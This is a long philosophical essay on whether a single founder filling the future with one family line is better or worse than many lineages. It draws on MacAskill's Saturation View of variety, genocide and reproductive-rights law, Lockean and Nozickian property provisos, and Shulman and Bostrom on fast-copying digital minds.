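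A couple carries less genetic variation than the population they came from. Their grandchildren, born to siblings, have an inbreeding coefficient of 1/4, so a grandchild's two copies of a gene differ about three quarters as often as they would in that population. If both partners come from the same population, which holds about 85 per cent of the species' variation, their family keeps roughly 64 per cent of the species' variation by this measure (0.75 × 0.85).

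The measure overstates how much diversity survives, because it mostly reflects common variants. Two people carry at most four versions of any gene between them, so nearly all rare versions disappear when everyone else's line ends. But a large family accumulates new mutations, and each child receives a new combination of the old variants. A couple, each with 23 pairs of chromosomes, could produce about 70 trillion combinations even if the chromosomes never exchanged pieces. Members of a family of clones would at first differ only by whatever mutations had occurred.

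We can't infer from any of this how many *types* the family would contain, because types concern what people's lives are like. Two unrelated accountants in the same town may live more similarly than two sisters, one a nun and the other a racing driver. Elsewhere in the *Theodicy*, Leibniz imagines Polish twins who have nearly everything in common at birth but are separated in childhood. Tartars take one and sell him to the Turks, and he loses his faith and dies in despair. The other falls into good hands and dies a devout Christian.

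Cultures can diverge in the same way. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands descend from the same Polynesian settlers as the Māori of New Zealand, and probably reached the islands about 500 years ago. Their ancestors' crops wouldn't survive there, so they lived on fish, seals and seabirds, and they adopted a law against killing one another. Māori on the mainland kept their gardens and fought from fortified hilltops. The settlers were a community rather than a single couple, and the two environments were very different. But their descendants developed very different ways of life within a few centuries, without any new ancestors from outside.

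Isolation helped the Moriori and Māori diverge, and a family spread across many planets that rarely communicated would probably diverge too. A hundred lineages on one planet, watching the same films and marrying one another, might instead become more alike. The founder is likely to be the greatest obstacle to variety in Family. Someone who wants to live on through descendants may also want them to share the founder's tastes, language and religion, and a founder who controls most of the resources could insist on it.

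Even the most tolerant founder might leave most possible kinds of life uncreated. MacAskill argues that a future could consist entirely of joyful and very diverse lives and still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, if all those lives came from human beginnings and nothing stranger ever existed. Suppose human-like types account for 1 per cent of the value that all possible types could contribute. Then neither Family nor Mixed can exceed 1 per cent of the maximum, however many people live and however happy they are.

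The difference between one family and a hundred looks small by comparison. On this view, a founder who let some descendants become quite unlike human beings would be preferable to one who preserved a hundred lineages exactly as they were. But the 1 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody knows whether minds unlike ours would have better experiences than ours, or any experiences at all.

### Better for nobody in particular

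Suppose the founder already has a daughter, Clara, and can decide how she will live. Her welfare would be 12 as one more watercolourist in a family of 10,000, or 11 as the family's only lighthouse keeper. With *k* at 1,000, her life adds more than 10,000 times as much to the score if she keeps the lighthouse.

Thornley objects to this kind of trade. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he writes that it seems obvious to him that Homogeneity is better than Variety. To get from Homogeneity to Variety, you have to make somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better. You can tell Clara that the universe is more varied, but the variety doesn't benefit anyone. Thornley adds that even the person who chose Variety wouldn't care about it after being born into that world. He quotes Bostrom's remark that the question about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it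 is to look at.

MacAskill agrees that the Saturation View violates Pareto. He replies that anyone who thinks Variety is better is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, and that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or wilderness apart from what they do for people. So people who value variety aren't alone in rejecting strict Pareto. This won't persuade someone who thinks wilderness matters only to the creatures in it. But many people think it's worse when one person has far more than another, even if the two will never meet and neither feels the difference. Those people already accept that a pattern can matter even if nobody experiences it.

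MacAskill's other reply returns to the single long life. If Clara chooses a year of varied pleasures over 365 repetitions of her best day, Clara-on-Tuesday gets less than she could have had, but she has no real complaint, because Clara's whole year is richer. This is hard to extend to a population, because Clara-on-Tuesday is also Clara, who has the rest of the year to enjoy, while Clara in her lighthouse never has the watercolourists' afternoons. MacAskill suggests that, morally, we may all be living one life, and concedes that this is partly a poetic way of putting it. Without some such claim, no one person enjoys the population's variety as Clara enjoys the variety of her year.

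MacAskill keeps a weaker version of Pareto, on which raising people's welfare always makes the outcome better if everyone's type stays the same. Someone who values variety could be more cautious still, and count it as a reason to create one population instead of another, but never as a reason to give an existing person a worse life. As we saw with the non-identity problem, choosing between different possible people needn't make any of them worse off. This view avoids the harshest cases, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on who already exists when the founder chooses.

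### Variety as a means

Variety among people makes company more interesting and disease less dangerous, and it lets people with different skills trade. These benefits might explain why Variety seems better than Homogeneity, even if variety doesn't matter for its own sake.

Lammens suspects that our intuitions count the same thing twice. If living among near-duplicates is dull, the dullness has already lowered the welfare of the people in Homogeneity. When someone stipulates that these people have the higher welfare, we say we accept it but still imagine them bored. A reader in a discussion of *The Saturation View* makes a similar point about films. You enjoy the twentieth viewing less because you know what happens, but if you had forgotten the first nineteen, you would enjoy it as much as the first. The watercolourists are in that position because none of them remembers anyone else's life.

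MacAskill agrees that variety is often useful, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for this. It's hard to know how much weight to give this intuition, because people who have always found repetition tedious may be unable to set the tedium aside, and the feeling that remains could be what Lammens describes. The film example isn't decisive either. Most of us would be content to enjoy a film again after forgetting it, but a composer who learned that she had spent ten years writing a symphony she had already written and forgotten might well think those years had been wasted, however much she had enjoyed them.

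Another reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests variety as a hedge against being wrong about what is good or which minds are conscious. Suppose a founder can create 10,000 people, who can be embodied, software or a mix. The founder believes that only one kind has lives of any value, worth 12 units each, and that it is equally likely to be either kind. Making them all one kind produces either 120,000 units or nothing, while making 5,000 of each produces 60,000 for certain. The expected total is 60,000 either way, so on the total view the founder has no reason to hedge. The hedge appeals only to someone who is willing to give up some expected value for safety, or who thinks the first 60,000 units matter more than the next.

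The case for variety is stronger if people can learn from one another. Suppose there are two untried ways of life, and each independently has an even chance of giving each person 12 or 6. If the founder picks one for all 10,000 people, the expected total is 90,000. If 1,000 people try them first, 500 in each, and the other 9,000 adopt whichever turns out better, the expected total is 103,500.

The Cosmos Institute thinks variety matters because we need it to discover what is valuable, and that MacAskill is mistaken to make it an end in itself. It follows John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can work out the best way to live by reasoning alone, and that a society learns by permitting "experiments in living". Mill took his epigraph from Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that people need a variety of situations, as well as freedom, to develop their powers.

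If variety is only a means of finding out how to live, there's no reason to keep it after we know. This is awkward for an argument from discovery in my numerical example, where everyone adopts the better way of life once the 1,000 have finished. Mill would answer that people differ in temperament, so different lives suit different people. That is a good answer for Mixed and for a family of siblings, but a weaker one for 10,000 near copies, who might all be happiest in the same way. The Cosmos Institute would presumably deny that discovery ever ends, and it may be right about a population with new problems to solve.

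If people do value variety for its own sake, it can be what MacAskill calls a *moral public good*, something that many people value but that each has little reason to provide alone. Suppose the family has a hundred branches of a hundred people each. Everyone could be a watercolourist with a wellbeing of 12, or each branch could take up a different way of life, with everyone at 11. With *k* at 1,000, choosing variety would raise the score from 0.99 to 52.4.

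Suppose each person would give up 0.05 units of welfare for every point on that score. If one branch changes alone, the score rises by about half a point. Its members value that at 0.03 units, so they won't give up a whole unit for it. If all the branches change together, the score rises by 51.4 points, which everyone values at about 2.6 units. Everyone would therefore prefer an agreement to be different, but they all keep painting without one.

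A founder can secure this variety without an agreement, by starting a hundred different communities. The hundred lineages in Mixed lack this advantage. They begin with different customs, but if one way of life is the most pleasant, each lineage has a reason to adopt it and hope that the others stay as they are.

### People too far away to meet

If near-duplicates add less value, how much a new life adds depends on who else exists. Suppose people in a distant galaxy already live the same 50 types of life as the founder's family, with a million units of welfare in each type. With *k* at 1,000, the founder's 10,000 descendants now add about 0.0001 to the universe's score instead of 35.3, even though their own lives are just as good and they will never hear of the other galaxy.

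The average view faces the same objection about ancient Egyptians, and Tarsney and colleagues raised it against a version of that view. MacAskill accepts that the Saturation View also makes the value of creating people depend on who else has lived. He argues that any view that values variety must do this, since a population is varied only if its members differ from one another. But he thinks the dependence is much milder than on the average view, because ancient Egyptians matter to the choice only if they resemble the people we might create. If two populations have nothing in common, we can simply add their values. And if trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to create something new instead.

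Tobias Häberli, another commenter on MacAskill's summary, doubts that this mildness helps much. The dependence disappears in ordinary cases but returns when the numbers are large enough, and an additional deep and happy life then adds almost nothing. We also can't find out how many people like us live in galaxies beyond our view. Critics use cases with enormous populations to object to the total view, so a rival view that is supposed to do better in those cases should be tested against them too.

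The problem is worst in an infinite universe. If the universe contains infinitely many people of every type, every type has already reached its ceiling, and nothing the founder does can add any value. MacAskill admits that we may live in such a universe. His preferred remedy is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely small quantities. Another happy life then makes the world better by an infinitely small amount. This ranks Family above an empty future, but the difference may seem too small to anyone who thinks that 10,000 good lives are a large improvement. The total view also has trouble with infinite worlds, but on that view we can still say that a life here is worth as much as it would be if nobody lived elsewhere.

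### Suffering that hardly counts

One of MacAskill's arguments for variety applies equally well to pain. A commenter called JKM asks us to imagine a torture slightly less bad than the worst possible one. If replacing some of the best moments with slightly lesser ones can improve a future, would replacing some of the less bad tortures with the worst make a terrible future better, by adding variety, or worse? JKM would simply want less suffering. MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell with many kinds of torture would be worse than one in which everybody suffers the single worst kind. Dante's hell and the Buddhist hells are varied, but partly so that the punishments can fit the sins.

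The view need not treat kinds of suffering as it treats kinds of joy. In his follow-up, MacAskill suggests that all bad experiences could belong to one type, so diversity among them would make no difference. It is harder to decide whether their badness has an upper limit.

Suppose it does, with *k* at 1,000 for bad lives as well as good ones. The founder has already created 10,000 people who suffer in the same way, each with a welfare of −50. Creating 10,000 more lowers the score by 0.000997, while adding one person with a new kind of life and a welfare of 1 raises it by 0.000999. Doubling the number of people in agony would therefore be an improvement if it came with one person whose life is barely good. Treating all suffering as one type doesn't solve the problem, because the founder's victims would then count for less whenever anyone had suffered enormously in any way.

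MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it the strongest argument against the view. Häberli argues that torture is just as bad for the victim even if other people have already suffered the same thing. One could set the ceiling for suffering so high that only an astronomical number of victims would bring us near it. The 10,000 would then count almost in full, but the problem would remain in principle.

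If the total badness of suffering has no ceiling, every victim counts in full, however many there are. But the total value of good lives still has a ceiling, so enough suffering would outweigh any amount of joy, even if each bad life were only very slightly worse than nothing. A billion billion galaxies of bliss would be worse than an empty universe if they also contained enough people whose lives had a value of −0.01. A tiny risk of enough suffering would also outweigh a near-certain utopia.

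MacAskill replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has some version of the cheap suffering problem when it is combined with maximising expected value. The total view avoids the problem because it sets no limit on how good or bad things can get, but anyone who accepts it must then accept that even a tiny chance of enough happiness is worth almost any amount of certain misery. A founder deciding between Family and Mixed could compromise by counting every miserable life in full and letting variety influence only the comparison between populations in which nearly everyone lives well. This isn't a complete theory, because it doesn't settle how much joy it takes to make up for the few whose lives go terribly.

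## Is anyone wronged when other family lines are shut out?

Suppose the founder puts a drug in the other 99 people's water that stops them from having children, and they blame bad luck. Each still has a welfare of 10. Nearly everyone would say the founder had wronged them. If the 99 had never wanted children, every number in the example would be the same, but nobody would have wronged them.

The value of an outcome therefore doesn't settle whether it was wrong to bring it about. Suppose the founder makes room for Family by killing the 99 halfway through their lives, so that each of them loses 5 units. On the total view, the murders reduce the total by 495 units, and Family is still better than Mixed by 9,505. Someone can accept this ranking and still think that nobody may commit murder to get the better outcome. Condemning the murders is harder for someone who thinks we should always do whatever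 has the best results. Such a person might reply that murder is wrong because it spreads fear, but that doesn't apply here because nobody is left to be afraid.

A founder could also end other family lines without violence by denying people the means to raise children, claiming unowned resources before they do, or outliving everyone else.

### Killing and forced sterilisation

If the founder murders a woman, she has as strong a complaint as anyone could have, and it has little to do with descendants. It would be just as strong if she were eighty and could no longer have children. Forced sterilisation leaves a woman alive but takes away a decision about her own body and family.

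International law recognises an interest in the decision to start a family. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, reprinted in the United Nations' *The International Bill of Human Rights* (2026), gives adult men and women "the right to marry and to found a family", whatever their race, nationality or religion. According to Utrecht University's *Article 16*, people at the time of the Declaration expected marriage to come before children, and saw the family as a building block of society as well as a private choice.

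The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. In the United Nations text, Article II(d) covers "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". The measures count as genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy the group, in whole or in part, "as such". The University of Nottingham's *Imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group* shows that the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, has the same wording. According to the Case Matrix Network's guide to the elements of the crime, prosecutors need not show that the measures themselves were calculated to destroy the group. They must still prove that the perpetrator intended to destroy it.

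Lawyers call this specific intent *dolus specialis*. In *Genocide and the International Court of Justice*, Schabas describes it as acting with a view to the group's destruction. He reports that the case law of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia supported a narrow reading that covers only physical or biological destruction. Preventing all births would be biological destruction even on that reading.

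But a family line isn't one of the four protected kinds of group. If the founder sterilised everyone outside one family, a defence lawyer could argue that the founder wanted space and had nothing against any nation or religion as such. A prosecutor could reply that the founder ended every other people as a means of getting the space, and that we intend the means we choose. It isn't obvious which argument a court would accept. The Rome Statute also lists enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and that charge doesn't require intent to destroy a group.

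### Whether anyone has a claim to descendants

The drug in the water interferes with people's freedom to have children. Whether they also have a claim to have descendants is a separate question. If they do, the founder would violate that claim just by letting their lines end.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar claim in *Petithory Lanzmann v. France* (2019). The son of the film-maker Claude Lanzmann and his wife had died of cancer at 23. After Lanzmann's death, his widow wanted to send their son's stored sperm to an establishment that could arrange assisted reproduction or surrogacy, because she hoped to become a grandmother and continue the family line. The court unanimously declared her application inadmissible. In its press release, *Refusal to allow Claude Lanzmann's widow to export her deceased son's sperm* (2019), it explained that the right to decide how and when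 to become a parent can't be transferred to somebody else, and that the right to respect for private and family life doesn't include a right to become a grandparent.

Two other women had a stronger case, because they wanted to become mothers. One wanted to export her dead husband's sperm to Spain, where posthumous conception was legal, and the other wanted to export embryos she had created with her late husband. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *France's sperm and embryo export ban upheld by ECtHR*, the court agreed that choosing what happens to one's embryos or gametes is part of self-determination, but it upheld the French ban because it thought the authorities had struck a fair balance between the competing interests.

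Courts can be wrong about morality, but there is a good reason to accept their distinction between a freedom and a claim. If a man had a claim to great-grandchildren, somebody would have a duty to provide them, most likely his children and grandchildren, who have as much right as he does to decide whether to become parents.

Lines also end without anyone doing wrong. In the model of random mating from the start, about one person in five eventually has no living descendants, and most of those people are just unlucky. If people had a claim to a surviving line, all of them would have been wronged. Each of the 99 can reasonably demand instead that nobody stops them from trying to have children.

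### The only landlord

A founder could formally respect people's freedom to have children and still make it useless. If one landlord lets only to childless couples, a couple who want a baby are inconvenienced but can rent from somebody else. If he owned every house in the country, the same rule would let him control who has children.

The founder can fairly say that refusing to help isn't the same as preventing when other people have enough resources to raise children on their own. This defense is much less convincing when they lack resources because the founder owns everything they would need. The founder's guards or the courts would then have to interfere to stop a hungry couple from planting a field.

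The founder could instead pay people to stay childless. Someone who prefers a large house and a quiet life to three children isn't wronged by taking the money. But a starving woman who is offered food to stay childless has no real choice, so her agreement doesn't excuse the founder.

People could also complain of unfairness even if nobody is poor. Suppose the available resources can support 10,000 new people. Equal shares would let each of the hundred people, including the founder, have 100 descendants. A woman who has the resources for two children is still free to found a family, but she may ask why the founder can have 10,000. If the founder earned the resources fairly from people who had plenty left, the founder has some answer. If the resources were unowned and the founder merely got there first, the answer depends on what getting there first entitles a person to.

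### Galaxies that nobody owns

People have argued for centuries about whether one founder could own everything. According to Locke's *Two Treatises of Government*, the royalist Robert Filmer thought God had made Adam the owner of the whole world, so that Adam's descendants could possess only what he granted or permitted them, or what they inherited from him. Locke denied at the start of the *Second Treatise* that Adam had any such dominion, and added that even if he had, his heirs would have had no right to it.

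In his chapter on property, Locke assumed instead that God gave the earth to "Mankind in common". A person could make part of it his own by working on it, at least where he left "enough, and as good" for others. Locke argued that a man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because a whole river is left. The founder in Family leaves nothing for other family lines, so this reasoning does not apply.

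Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gave this condition, the *Lockean proviso*, a weaker reading. In his version, someone who takes an unowned thing doesn't gain a permanent right to own and bequeath it if the taking leaves people who can no longer use it worse off. Having fewer things left to claim doesn't count as being worse off. The taker may also compensate these people so that, on balance, they are no worse off.

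The proviso still restricts owners after they acquire something. A man who owns a water hole can't charge whatever he likes once all the other water holes in the desert have dried up, even if this wasn't his fault. The owner of an island can't order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. No one can get round the proviso by taking some of the drinking water and buying the rest. So a founder who had legally bought every farm on Earth couldn't use them to starve the 99.

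Distant galaxies are different, because nobody needs them to stay alive. If the founder settles a galaxy that the 99 would never have reached, they are no worse off, and Nozick's proviso permits the claim. If they could have gone there and raised children, they have lost something. Suppose losing that chance makes each of them 5 units worse off. The founder can then satisfy the proviso by making each of them 5 units better off in some other way, 495 units in total, and keep a galaxy that will support 120,000 units of welfare. The proviso doesn't require the 99 to agree to this exchange. Anyone who thinks people should be able to refuse compensation for losing the chance to have a family will find the proviso too weak.

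The founder closely resembles another of Nozick's cases, in which someone finds a medicinal substance in an out-of-the-way place and takes the whole supply. At first this makes nobody worse off, since no one else knew about it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that somebody else would have found it, and Nozick suggests that this might justify limiting the finder's right to bequeath it. Similarly, if other people would have reached the founder's galaxy in 500 years, the founder's heirs might have to share it after that.

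Shutting out the other lines undermines this remedy. The people who could have demanded a share in 500 years would have been descendants of the 99, and in Family they never exist. Nozick's condition protects people whose position gets worse, so it doesn't protect lines that have already ended.

A stricter proviso would stop the founder much earlier. Under the one in Spafford's *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* (2023), an owner's claim fails if complying with it would leave even one person worse off than in the nearest possible world where the owner never existed. It also fails if the owner could make someone worse off by giving up some claims and keeping others.

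Spafford illustrates the last condition with an explorer who claims a waterfall and a hiker who wants to swim there every morning. The hiker doesn't know that her sunscreen would make the only drinking water taste of soap forever. If the explorer keeps her out completely, she is better off. But if the explorer allows one swim and then forbids the rest, she gets soapy water and no more swimming. Since ownership would give the explorer the power to do this, the waterfall stays unowned. He concludes that practically nobody owns any natural resources.

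By Spafford's test, the founder couldn't own any galaxy that somebody else would have used. The founder might be able to own a galaxy that only the founder's ships could ever reach, because without the founder nobody would have had it. But the test also implies that nobody owns a vegetable patch, which is a strong objection to using it to restrain one dynasty.

The choice between such readings matters a great deal. Cohen's *Nozick on Appropriation* says libertarians believe that once people have rightly acquired natural resources, nobody may take or limit what they own, however unequal the holdings become. If they are right, a single lawful claim could decide whose descendants fill a galaxy for billions of years. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean ‘Enough-and-as-Good’ Proviso*, argues that Lockeans have yet to show how to apply the proviso without undermining an intuition that guides their theory.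 Locke's original wording seems closest to right in the founder's case. It lets the founder take a very large share of a very large universe, but not nearly all of it while others want some.

### The last person alive

Suppose a plague kills the other 99 people through no fault of the founder, who then fills the future with descendants. No living person from another family line has a complaint, because there are none left.

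The 10,000 people who would have existed in Mixed aren't wronged either. If failing to create someone wronged her, every choice would wrong an enormous number of people, and a founder can't owe existence to everyone who might exist. Choosing Mixed would wrong the 10,000 descendants in Family, and either choice would wrong all the other people whom the same resources could have produced.

The last survivor could still make a much worse future than necessary without wronging anybody. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that on many views it is good to create happy people, but that people who don't exist can't complain. They worry that we might overlook the question for this reason.

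The founder may still owe something to the dead. Imagine that the 99 left frozen embryos and letters asking whoever survived to raise them. If the founder had promised to do so, throwing the embryos away would break that promise. Without a promise, the duty is weaker and perhaps doesn't exist. But if a founder with room for 10,000 people refuses to raise a child from one of these embryos only because she would be the neighbours', the founder treats the neighbours' last wish with contempt. Most of us would think less of the founder for that, whether or not the dead can be wronged.

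### When a people ends

Ending a hundred lineages could also end whole peoples, with their languages, songs and ways of burying the dead. Much of the harm falls on individuals. An old man may have nobody left to talk to in his own language, and parents may have spent their lives preserving a tradition, expecting someone to take it over. These people have complaints of their own if the founder forced this on them.

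It is less clear whether the loss of a people is bad beyond what its members lose. The Genocide Convention treats a people as distinct from the sum of its family lines. Article II's definition of genocide includes forcibly transferring a group's children to another group. Those children may grow up, marry and have many descendants, so every line could survive while the people disappears.

Customs could also outlast the family lines that once practised them, for as long as somebody wants to keep them up. The founder's descendants could learn Welsh, play the gamelan and keep Passover, since children learn a language from whoever speaks it to them. But the peoples themselves might still be lost. If being Jewish or Māori depends partly on descent, a stranger who learns the customs perfectly doesn't continue the people, although her own family might start a new one.

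Suppose the last 500 speakers of a language choose to raise their children in another one, and nobody has bullied or impoverished them into it. They do no wrong, and they may have excellent reasons. Many people would still find it sad when the language died, even if the last speaker didn't mind. Some of that sadness is regret at losing variety, and some is regret at losing a historical source. The rest may be a sense that people built something together over many generations and that it deserved to go on.

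Someone who thinks every loss must be a loss for somebody will deny that a culture's disappearance can be bad if it harms no one. Even someone who accepts this needn't think that founders must preserve every culture forever. Cultures change completely without anyone interfering, and making children keep up a dying tradition would wrong them. The most a founder plausibly owes other peoples is to leave them free to continue and, if they can't, to preserve their records and teach what they knew.

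### A race to become the founder

The forum writer who imagined one person's copy enjoying a solar system suggested that egalitarian rules prevent a ruinous race for the founder's place. A standard economic model shows how bad such a race can be. Suppose a hundred people compete for a prize worth *V* to whoever wins it, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Someone who spends *x* while the others spend *Y* altogether expects to gain

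*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

When each contestant does what is best for themselves, each spends 99*V*/10,000. If the prize is worth 1,000 units, that is 9.9 units each, or 990 in total. Each contestant has a 1 per cent chance of winning, so each spends 9.9 units to win 10 on average. If they agreed to divide the prize equally, and dividing it wasted nothing, each would get 10 units without spending anything.

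This gives the hundred a strong reason to make an agreement, and a founder who breaks it wrongs everyone who kept it. But the agreement doesn't have to produce Mixed. A fair lottery for the founder's place would also prevent the race and give everyone the same average gain. If the winner then chose Family, the losers might be disappointed, but they could hardly call it unfair. People who disliked the risk of ending up with nothing would prefer to divide the prize.

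The argument also protects only people who could have competed. Preventing a race is a good reason for equality among rivals, but if one person is certain to win from the start, that person gains nothing by agreeing to share, and people with no chance of winning have nothing to offer. Equality for the weakest people therefore needs a better justification. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, raise a similar worry about theories that weight people's interests by bargaining power. They think these theories come "perilously close" to the view that might makes right and offer no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable.

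### Claims that multiply with copies

A better reason, and the usual one, is that everyone counts equally, regardless of power. But a founder who can make copies can use this principle against the 99, since each copy would also count equally.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds that could copy themselves as fast as hardware allowed. Their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in several centuries. If each new mind has the same moral claims as anyone else, the combined claims of a fast-copying population soon exceed everyone else's.

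Suppose a public fund divides 10,000 units a year equally among a hundred people, so each gets 100. One of them, the founder, then makes 9,900 digital copies, and everyone's share falls to one unit. The founder and the copies now collect 9,901 units, and the other 99 people collect 99. If a human body needs 20 units a year and a digital mind needs half a unit, the 99 will starve even though the rule gives everyone an equal share. The copies could also outvote them by a hundred to one on any proposal to change the rule.

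Dividing the fund according to need or benefit wouldn't save humans because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the resources that keep a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. They see two ways to avoid this result. People could favor humans over minds with equal moral status and greater need, which may resemble doctrines of racial supremacy. Or they could restrict the copying of digital minds, though a similar restriction on humans would violate reproductive freedom.

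Restricting copying seems easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely change their rules, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond large enough to support their children, or by giving each person a quota. Someone who made exact duplicates of themselves might have to share one vote with all of them. These limits would apply to humans and machines alike, so imposing them needn't show contempt for either.

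A quota of a hundred descendants each would leave all hundred people free to found a family, and would still prevent the founder from having 10,000. The vote-sharing rule is harder on the copies, who are people who didn't choose to exist and who each get about a ten-thousandth of a vote because of something the founder did. It would be fairer to settle the numbers before anyone makes a copy, when a limit restricts only the founder. Once the copies exist, they have claims of their own, and a rule that seemed reasonable beforehand may treat 9,900 people as less than citizens.

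### Descendants of a crime

If the founder ignores every such rule and murders the 99, the descendants will still exist, and most will be born long after the crime. Their origin might seem to make their lives worth less.

Shulman and Bostrom cite the *Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination*, which Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2014. According to the principle, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. This fits what most people think about ordinary children. A girl whose father is a murderer matters as much as her classmates and can enjoy her birthday party as much as they enjoy theirs.

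Subtracting value from every life that traces back to an injustice would also lower the value of our own lives. If the models of common ancestry are roughly right, everyone alive today descends from the same people who lived several thousand years ago, and those people must have included conquerors and rapists. If we subtracted 12 units, so that each of the founder's descendants added nothing, we would have to conclude that our own good lives add nothing either, and hardly anyone would accept that.

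It makes more sense to count the crime once, as a terrible event in the founder's history. Someone might think it much worse than the loss of 495 units of welfare it caused. But the happiness of the founder's descendants neither makes the crime worse nor excuses it.

Her property is different. Nozick thinks the proviso still applies to a thing when it passes to a new owner, and we can say something similar about stolen goods. If any of the 99 survived, or had children in hiding, the founder's descendants may have to give back land they did nothing wrong to inherit. If nobody survived, there may be no one to give it back to, so a founder who leaves no survivors leaves her descendants with fewer debts. This is a reason to stop such founders early and punish them severely, but not to value their grandchildren less.

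### Sharing with people who want different things

A founder who doesn't want to wrong anyone could share the future with other family lines, and may give up surprisingly little by doing so. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money.

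The same is possible with galaxies. Some people might want to live near our Sun while others don't care where they live, and some might want resources soon while others can wait. In another of their examples, most people want a pleasant future by common-sense standards and a minority want the greatest total welfare. If the first group had the Milky Way and the second had every other galaxy within reach, both would get almost everything they wanted.

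Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar compromise, in which digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into welfare get 99.99 per cent of the resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think that, from an ordinary human perspective, it could also be more than 90 per cent as desirable as giving humans everything, because the total resources would be enormous.

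The founder could make the same offer. If the future can support 10 trillion people, 0.01 per cent of it can support a billion, or about ten million descendants for each of the other 99. That would satisfy anyone who wanted children, grandchildren and a town named after them. It would not satisfy a demand for equal shares, but each of the 99 would have a real chance to found a family. In our original example, with only 10,000 new people, the same percentage would allow just one child among all 99.

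### Two people who each want everything

Compromises that require little sacrifice depend on someone being easy to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think two parties gain much less from trade if both care about the distant future as much as the present, and both value each additional galaxy as much as the last. Suppose two founders have ten galaxies each, and a galaxy full of one founder's copies is worth nothing to the other. Neither will give up a galaxy for less than a galaxy in return, so neither gains from trading.

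Similar aims can make this worse. Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods, and no single act of worship can serve both. Each of them could probably make a better bargain with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other. Two would-be founders of dynasties are in the same position as Annie and Bob.

The exception is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a *hybrid good*, a use of resources that both parties value highly. For example, if one person values only bliss and another only wisdom, they could agree to create people who are both blissful and wise.

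Descent can also be a hybrid good. If each of the two founders only wants everyone in the future to be their descendant, one founder's children can marry the other's, and all later generations will descend from both. Each founder then has twenty galaxies of descendants instead of ten. Ninety-eight other people could join on the same terms, and after enough generations everyone would descend from all hundred.

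This doesn't help founders who want copies of themselves or descendants with no other ancestors. It also doesn't help founders who care about their share of the genes, because a child of both families gets half from each, so to them twenty galaxies of half-shares are worth the same as ten galaxies of full shares. A founder's wish for descendants is easy to reconcile with other people's wishes unless the founder also wants others to have none.

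Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may think the world is worse than it would be without her. Someone who wanted a founder's galaxies could threaten to create miserable copies of the founder. Even a few such threats, if carried out, could cancel much of the good from sharing.

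The terms also depend on when people bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who bargain before they are rich may be content with goods they soon have enough of, but once rich, they may want every additional galaxy as much as the last. Power matters because a founder who already controls nearly everything doesn't need anyone's agreement. Before the race began, the same person might have had one chance in a hundred of winning, and would have lost nothing on average by promising to share equally.
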